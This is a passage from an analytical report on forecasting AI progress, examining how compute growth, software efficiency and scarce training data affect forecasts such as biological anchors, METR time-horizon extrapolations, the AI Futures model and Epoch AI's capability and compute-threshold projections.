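The second objection concerns what the research finds. The largest known gains in pre-training, from the Transformer and the corrected division of compute, grew with the size of the run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

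C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T = 100 and A = 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but doubling it again to 200 changes nothing, because the run is too small to benefit. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000. AI researchers could find better and better algorithms for years without any visible effect until someone paid for a larger run.

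Forethought points out that dependence on scale can also be an argument for faster progress. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at the current level. Extrapolating from past rates at constant compute, which were slower than the headline figures, could then underestimate future progress. An idea that nobody could have tested with small runs may be easy to recognise with large ones, so a loop that starts after several more years of growth in compute might go much further than one that starts now. This widens the range of outcomes without showing which is more likely, and on this argument later progress still depends on earlier growth in compute.

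Progress can also stall when AI helps with only one part of the work. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 55 percent as much compute, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even an infinite improvement in that process could only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" in such cases, with rapid gains at first and a slowdown once the other process takes most of the compute.

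Adding more AI researchers brings diminishing returns, a limit that λ represents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If λ were 0.5, together they would make only 173 times as much progress as a single agent. Making each agent more capable would not run into this particular limit, so the loop depends more on the quality of AI researchers than on their number.

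One experiment suggests that agents run out of ideas early. METR had them speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The result comes from a single agent run in a project that people had already optimised heavily, so it is better evidence about the returns from spending more on the same agents than about what stronger models could do.

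### Research aimed at runs of a fixed size

Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that developers found algorithms that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. A company that expects five times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best at today's scale. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for them, as university groups with few chips already do.

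Some evidence suggests that such improvements exist. Even if hardware had not become cheaper, the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level, far below the frontier, would have fallen by nearly half every year since 2019. But much of that drop came from better text and fuller use of chips, which both have limits, and some of the methods came from work on larger models.

Data work may be easier to automate than the design of new algorithms. Epoch AI rated 62 research tasks and judged that, at frontier companies, AI already leads in generating training data and launching runs, while people still decide what to work on and how to allocate compute. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pre-training text gives a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about reinforcement learning tasks, which AI systems could help design in growing numbers. That would ease a shortage that money and chips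 alone have not solved and raise capability without a larger pre-training run.

AI-built tasks are most reliable where a program can check the answer. The loop may therefore improve AI's abilities in mathematics, programming and the optimisation of training software faster than its other abilities. This would be enough to keep the loop going if those are the abilities AI research needs. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it could be an early sign of this uneven progress.

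### Total research compute as a proxy

Total research compute includes much of the compute that a single training run leaves out, such as that used for experiments, synthetic data, teacher models and AI systems that do research. It would probably have been the better guide to capability in 2025, when GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop.

Research compute affects how fast software improves, while a model's capability depends on all the software improvements so far and on the size of its training run. Forecasters should therefore compare research compute with the yearly gain in capability, and use the compute of single training runs only to compare models built with similar software.

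Research compute is also a poor measure for comparing companies, because those behind the frontier can copy published methods and learn from stronger models' outputs. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, but Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from its outputs. The measure should work better for the leading company, which has fewer others to copy.

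Total research compute is a weaker measure when AI systems do the research themselves, which is the case that matters most here. As AI replaces human researchers, compute accounts for more of the research effort, but each unit of it also achieves more as the models improve. If this feedback loop sustained itself, progress would accelerate even with constant research compute, and forecasts based on either training compute or total research compute would be too slow. For now, the 2026 evidence favours total research compute as the better proxy for the pace of frontier progress, since AI still mainly assists people and experiments still need chips.

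Testing this would require several years of figures from at least one leading developer, with separate spending on staff, experiments, final training runs and AI systems that do research, along with capability scores for internal models. If yearly capability gains followed total research compute while final runs stayed the same size, that would support total research compute as the broader measure. Gains that kept accelerating while total research compute and final runs both stayed constant would support a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research.

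Developers could also measure the parameters directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Testing new algorithms in training runs of several sizes would show which gains need scale. Companies have published almost none of this information, though Denain and Wu expect that stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic could reveal some of the spending, as listings did for MiniMax and Z.ai.

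## Forecasts built on training compute, recalculated

In most compute-based forecasts, the forecaster projects the growth of training compute, multiplies it by an assumed rate of software progress to get effective compute, and estimates when that will be enough for some capability. A data shortage could make the result wrong because extra compute may add less capability and because software progress, much of which has come from better text, may slow. The three forecasts below treat software progress very differently, but none includes a limit on the supply of data.

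### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so it can replace a vague question about the future of AI with one about FLOP. Cotra began with the compute needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this figure, so she took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected algorithmic progress, the price of compute and the amount developers would spend. For each year, the model gives the probability that a developer could afford the required compute.

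Data matter in this model only because processing them takes compute. The compute requirement rises steeply if each training example has to cover years of activity instead of seconds, but the model doesn't limit how many examples are available.

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Efficiency therefore rose by about 68 percent a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built.

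Cotra's assumption about software progress came to about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The rate observed since then is about 200 percent, or threefold. Cotra's combined figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI data, put the growth at 10.7-fold. On a log scale, software accounts for about three quarters of the gap, and faster growth in compute accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error in the software estimate to the choice of AlexNet, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

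Suppose transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 had in 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in 21.6 years, around 2042, whereas 10.7-fold growth would take 11.7 years, until about 2032. The full model covers a wide range of compute requirements, and its median was about 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a similar model that allowed for AI speeding up research, with a median of 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

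Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecast date, but Cotra moved her original median to 2040 in 2022. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), she wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Her 2020 model gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect. The critic Marius Hobbhahn had blamed such overconfidence on using single fixed values for inputs like algorithmic progress.

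*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses predictions from a forecasting tournament as inputs to Cotra's model. The model gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the forecasters themselves predicted.

### Time horizons if compute growth slows

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks, at a 50 percent success rate, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper includes a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A month of working time is about eight doublings longer. At 218 days per doubling, that would take 4.8 years, so AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by late 2029.

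This extrapolation depends on the calendar alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the calendar with compute. They assumed that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and that experiments drive algorithmic progress:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The second equation is the innovation model that Cunningham and colleagues use, with experimental compute as the only research input. Dividing it by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

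growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1 percent rise in effective compute. Since time horizon and compute had both grown steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whatever the values of β and λ.

The recalculated forecast uses OpenAI's total research and training compute for 2018 to 2025, reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. For later years it uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. These inputs move the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

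This model derives the rate of software progress instead of assuming it. The result is 3.5-fold a year, with a wide 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. With human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The equations leave out data, but data affect the evidence for γ. To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with compute but levelled off for the largest models. The team suggested that this happened because Meta had trained every Llama size on the same text. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount that would have reached the same loss under compute-optimal training, and the fit improved.

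By the 2022 scaling law, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters on Llama's 15 trillion tokens takes 8.75 times the compute but improves the model as much as a 17-fold increase in compute-optimal training would, because the smallest model was far from compute-optimal. Going from 70 to 405 billion takes 5.8 times the compute but is equivalent to only a 5.2-fold increase. The adjustment is sensible for estimating γ, but the forecast then holds only if future models are trained on more text as they grow.

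The same adjustment lowers the forecast. With γ estimated at 0.454 and software unchanged, a thousandfold rise in training compute should multiply the time horizon by 1,000^0.454 ≈ 23. If text is fixed at 15 trillion tokens, the earlier calculations make that rise equivalent to a 460-fold rise when repeated text keeps much of its value, or a 36-fold rise when repetition carries a penalty. The time horizon then grows about 16-fold in the first case and 5-fold in the second. A forecaster who ignores the data limit could therefore overstate the contribution of compute by about 40% or by more than a factor of four, depending on which scaling law holds.

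So far, the forecast has been too slow. It predicts a slowdown starting around 2028 and stays close to the old trend until then. That trend implied a time horizon of about two and a half hours in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the 95 percent interval, 5.3 hours, is about twice what the trend implied. Something other than the past relationship with compute has sped up progress, though this does not refute the link between compute and time horizons. One candidate is AI labour speeding up research, which the forecast's model assumes cannot happen.

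### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, describes a model in which effective compute is training compute times software efficiency. Software improves through research effort, which depends on coding labour, experimental compute and research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. As AI systems get better at coding and research, they add to that effort.

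The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the December 2025 version, the team decided what time horizon such a system would need and extrapolated METR's trend to find the corresponding effective compute. They also projected that compute and staff would grow more slowly than before. This slower growth moved the milestone back by about a year compared with their previous model, and including experimental compute as an input added about another year.

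Software contributes most of the progress in most of the simulations. According to one of the modellers, the model treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute. By the estimates given earlier, training compute rose only about fivefold between the two, so software would have to account for a factor of about 2,000. Over 29 months, that is about 24-fold a year, eight times the rate in the baseline used below.

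The model has no separate equation for data and implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, thought that modelling data separately would probably delay the milestones a little, at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on. Partly for this reason, he moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2029 to 2030 out of general caution.

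Both adjustments now look like mistakes, because progress was faster than the model had predicted. By spring 2026 the two had brought their medians forward to mid-2030 and mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. They explained that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

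Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They read the assessment as showing that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough to make human researchers unnecessary, in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In the simulations that match the acceleration, the median arrival date is February 2027.

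That date deserves caution because it rests mainly on one assessment of one company, with most of the best evidence removed, and because the team had not worked out why its model had failed. The group's forecasts have also missed in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Much of the swing between forecasts comes from how they treat AI's effect on research, and almost none comes from the supply of data.

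### A back-test on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can also skip the theory and use the past gain in capability for each tenfold rise in compute. Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning is 6 ECI points a year. With compute growing by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, that is about 9 points per tenfold rise. The 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared would be 20 points per tenfold rise, if compute kept growing at the same rate.

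Someone who used the old rate in September 2024 and predicted the growth of compute correctly would have forecast a gain of 12 points over the next two years. The trend for reasoning models gives 28 points over the same period. At the old rate, that gain would have taken until May 2029, so the forecast would have been more than two and a half years too late.

OpenAI's models provide a second test. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, estimated compute rose almost tenfold:

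| Step | Old rate | New rate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5 or 6 points lower | 12 to 14 points lower | GPT-5 was better |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 9 points higher | 20 points higher | 16 points higher |

The new rate fits the second step better than the old one does, but fits the first step worse. It describes how two trends have moved together and does not measure the effect of extra compute. The figure of 20 also assumes that frontier compute kept to its long-run trend. OpenAI's compute grew only threefold a year between GPT-4 and Astra, and at that pace 14 points a year would be 29 points for each tenfold rise in compute.

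Reasoning probably accounts for the change by getting more out of the same training, which raises the points gained per order of magnitude of effective compute. Faster software progress alone would have to be very fast to explain it. With software improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so the old trend of 6 points a year works out at about 5 points per order. At that rate, 14 points a year would require 2.75 orders, of which software would have to supply 2.05. That is more than a hundredfold improvement a year, well above Ho's 80 percent range.

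The rate may already have changed again. In METR's main measurement, Anthropic's scores rise by about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index. If all developers improved at that pace while compute kept growing on trend, each tenfold increase in compute would correspond to a gain of 41 points.

### What slower compute and scarce data would do

The back-tested forecast was too low, whereas scarce data would make forecasts too high. A rough estimate of that error starts from a baseline that adds 0.70 orders of magnitude a year from compute to 0.48 from software. The software figure is the threefold annual rate in the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

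In the slower-compute case, training compute grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing at this rate. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, but only if developers devote more of their chips to a single run or train for longer. Training costs now rise 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, so training compute grows about fivefold. For it to grow only 2.5-fold, growth in spending would have to fall to about 1.7-fold.

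| Assumption | Compute | Software | Total orders a year | Slower than baseline by | Years to make five years' baseline progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 | – | 5.0 |
| Compute slows, software is unaffected | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 25 percent | 6.7 |
| Compute slows, software slows in proportion | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 43 percent | 8.8 |
| Scarce data halve the worth of compute | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 30 percent | 7.1 |
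| Gains from better data stop | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 27 percent | 6.8 |
| Scarce data halve the worth of compute and gains from better data stop | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 56 percent | 11.4 |

The percentages come from unrounded figures. The row in which software slows in proportion matches the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where compute drives both terms.

Halving the value of compute is a pessimistic but reasonable reading of the experiments on repeated text. Under the penalty law, a thousandfold rise in compute on fixed text is worth 1.56 orders of magnitude instead of 3. The gains from averaging several models also imply a loss of about half. Under the milder law, in which repeated text keeps more of its value, the same rise is worth 2.66 orders, and total progress would be only 7 percent slower. These reductions apply only after developers have used up the text, which happens around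 2028 on the central estimate.

The calculation takes its estimate of the contribution from better data from Patel and Han's 2026 comparison of training text and model recipes from different years. Better text accounted for about 65 percent of the progress in that comparison, measured in orders of magnitude. The share may be smaller for frontier models, and data is unlikely to stop improving completely while developers spend billions of dollars a year on new data.

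In the worst row, the data shortage slows progress to 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. If the ECI kept its present relation to effective compute, the frontier would then gain about 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, and all of the acceleration since 2024 would be lost.

These slowdowns are small compared with the uncertainty about software. Ho's range for software progress, 2-fold to 50-fold a year, is 0.3 to 1.7 orders. With compute at 0.70, the total could be anything from 1.0 to 2.4 orders a year, a span of 1.4, while the worst row loses only 0.66 from the baseline. The rate of software progress also changes how much each problem matters:

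| Slowdown relative to normal progress at each software rate | 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows, software is unaffected | 30 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent | 13 percent |
| Compute slows, software slows in proportion | 43 percent | 43 percent | 43 percent | 43 percent |
| Scarce data halve the worth of compute | 35 percent | 30 percent | 21 percent | 15 percent |
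| Gains from better data stop | 20 percent | 27 percent | 39 percent | 46 percent |
| Scarce data halve the worth of compute and gains from better data stop | 55 percent | 56 percent | 59 percent | 61 percent |

Fast software progress makes a forecast depend less on compute and more on data. If software improves 50-fold a year and 65 percent of that comes from better text, losing those gains removes 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, more than compute contributes. If compute also counts for half as much, the total falls to 0.94 orders a year, still below the ordinary baseline. A forecaster who expects fast software progress therefore needs to know where that progress comes from before dismissing a shortage of data.

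The sum leaves out AI systems that speed up research. If they doubled the baseline rate of software progress to 0.96 orders of magnitude, the total with slower compute would be 1.36, which is above the baseline. The sum also treats a unit of effective compute as equally valuable whatever its source, which the back-test gives good reason to doubt.

### Forecasts of compute itself

Some forecasts cover training compute but not capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first such model in Epoch AI's database was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

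The projection starts with the largest training run of each year, calculated from hardware investment, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributes the year's other models below that maximum in the pattern seen since 2010. The total number of models and the number close to the maximum are separate inputs. In the median case, the cluster used for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030. The count is 61 with a $30 billion cluster and few developers near the frontier, and 528 with a $1 trillion cluster and many developers near it.

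A shortage of text need not affect the count, because text is not an input. A developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP on repeated text, generated text or reinforcement learning, and the operations still count. The shortage would matter if disappointing results led companies to stop paying for larger runs. Epoch AI's low case assumes such disappointment, and its count still grows about sixfold between 2027 and 2030.

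Counts of this kind do become a less reliable guide to capability. The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. If extra compute on old text adds little, more models will cross that threshold without being much more capable. Software progress causes the opposite problem. If it cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 would take only about 4 × 10²³ in early 2030. Many models as capable as the first to cross the threshold would then fall far below it.

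GPT-5 outperformed a model trained with four or five times as much compute, but its own compute is estimated at about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small error in the estimate could change whether it counts. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, appear as a single entry. The forecast remains useful for planning power supplies, chip production or a regulator's workload, but it has become a poor guide to how many dangerous models there will be.

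### Ways to correct a forecast

One correction is to model data separately. Instead of raw compute, the forecaster would use the compute-optimal equivalent, as Whitfill and colleagues did for the Llama models, and let it fall behind actual compute once text runs short. The forecast would then model the shortage explicitly and give it a date. But the value of a thousandfold rise in compute varies by more than a factor of ten depending on which scaling law the forecaster chooses. Leading developers also keep their token counts secret, and a model of pre-training text would miss the supply of reinforcement learning tasks, which may now matter more. For now, a rough adjustment like Lifland's is probably as good as a detailed equation, provided the forecaster states the size of the adjustment.

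Tying software progress to compute corrects a different mistake, the assumption that algorithms will keep improving at the old rate when training runs stop growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns that progress might be much slower in that case, because some algorithms only help at larger scales. He counts METR's finding that there is no foreseeable bottleneck as evidence against this. In the calculation above, tying software progress to compute increases the loss due to slower compute growth from 25 to 43 percent.

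But the evidence for a strict link is weak because compute and research staff grew together for years. Assuming that software progress depends entirely on compute also rules out faster progress from AI researchers, a possibility that has since upset the forecasts. A partial link is easier to defend. If half of software progress depends on compute, the slowdown is 34 percent.

The third option is to extrapolate measured capability directly, without modeling its causes. This doesn't require knowing the exchange rate, and the trend already includes the effects of whatever developers have done about data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early results on four measures and scored each on how well it forecast later results, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for models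 without reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models.

Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test cannot determine how fast progress will be. Nobody could have drawn the trend line for reasoning models before September 2024, and extrapolation cannot predict the next change of this kind.

Forecasters who noticed the change still had to decide whether it would last. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he often set his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that they were too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. The score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80 percent success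 by the end of 2026, and it did so in April of that year.

Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at 50 percent success by the end of the year, and within two months she thought this was much too low. But METR's tests contain few very long tasks, and the 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With estimates this uncertain, the trend could change considerably before anyone noticed.

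The available measures are also weighted towards tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That may be because developers have not trained models for such conditions, but WeirdML also has little data from before reasoning models.

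*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those observed on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast by roughly 20 months, since it equals about five doublings and horizons have recently doubled every four months. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates the speed of progress in real work, and a fixed correction won't make the forecast accurate.
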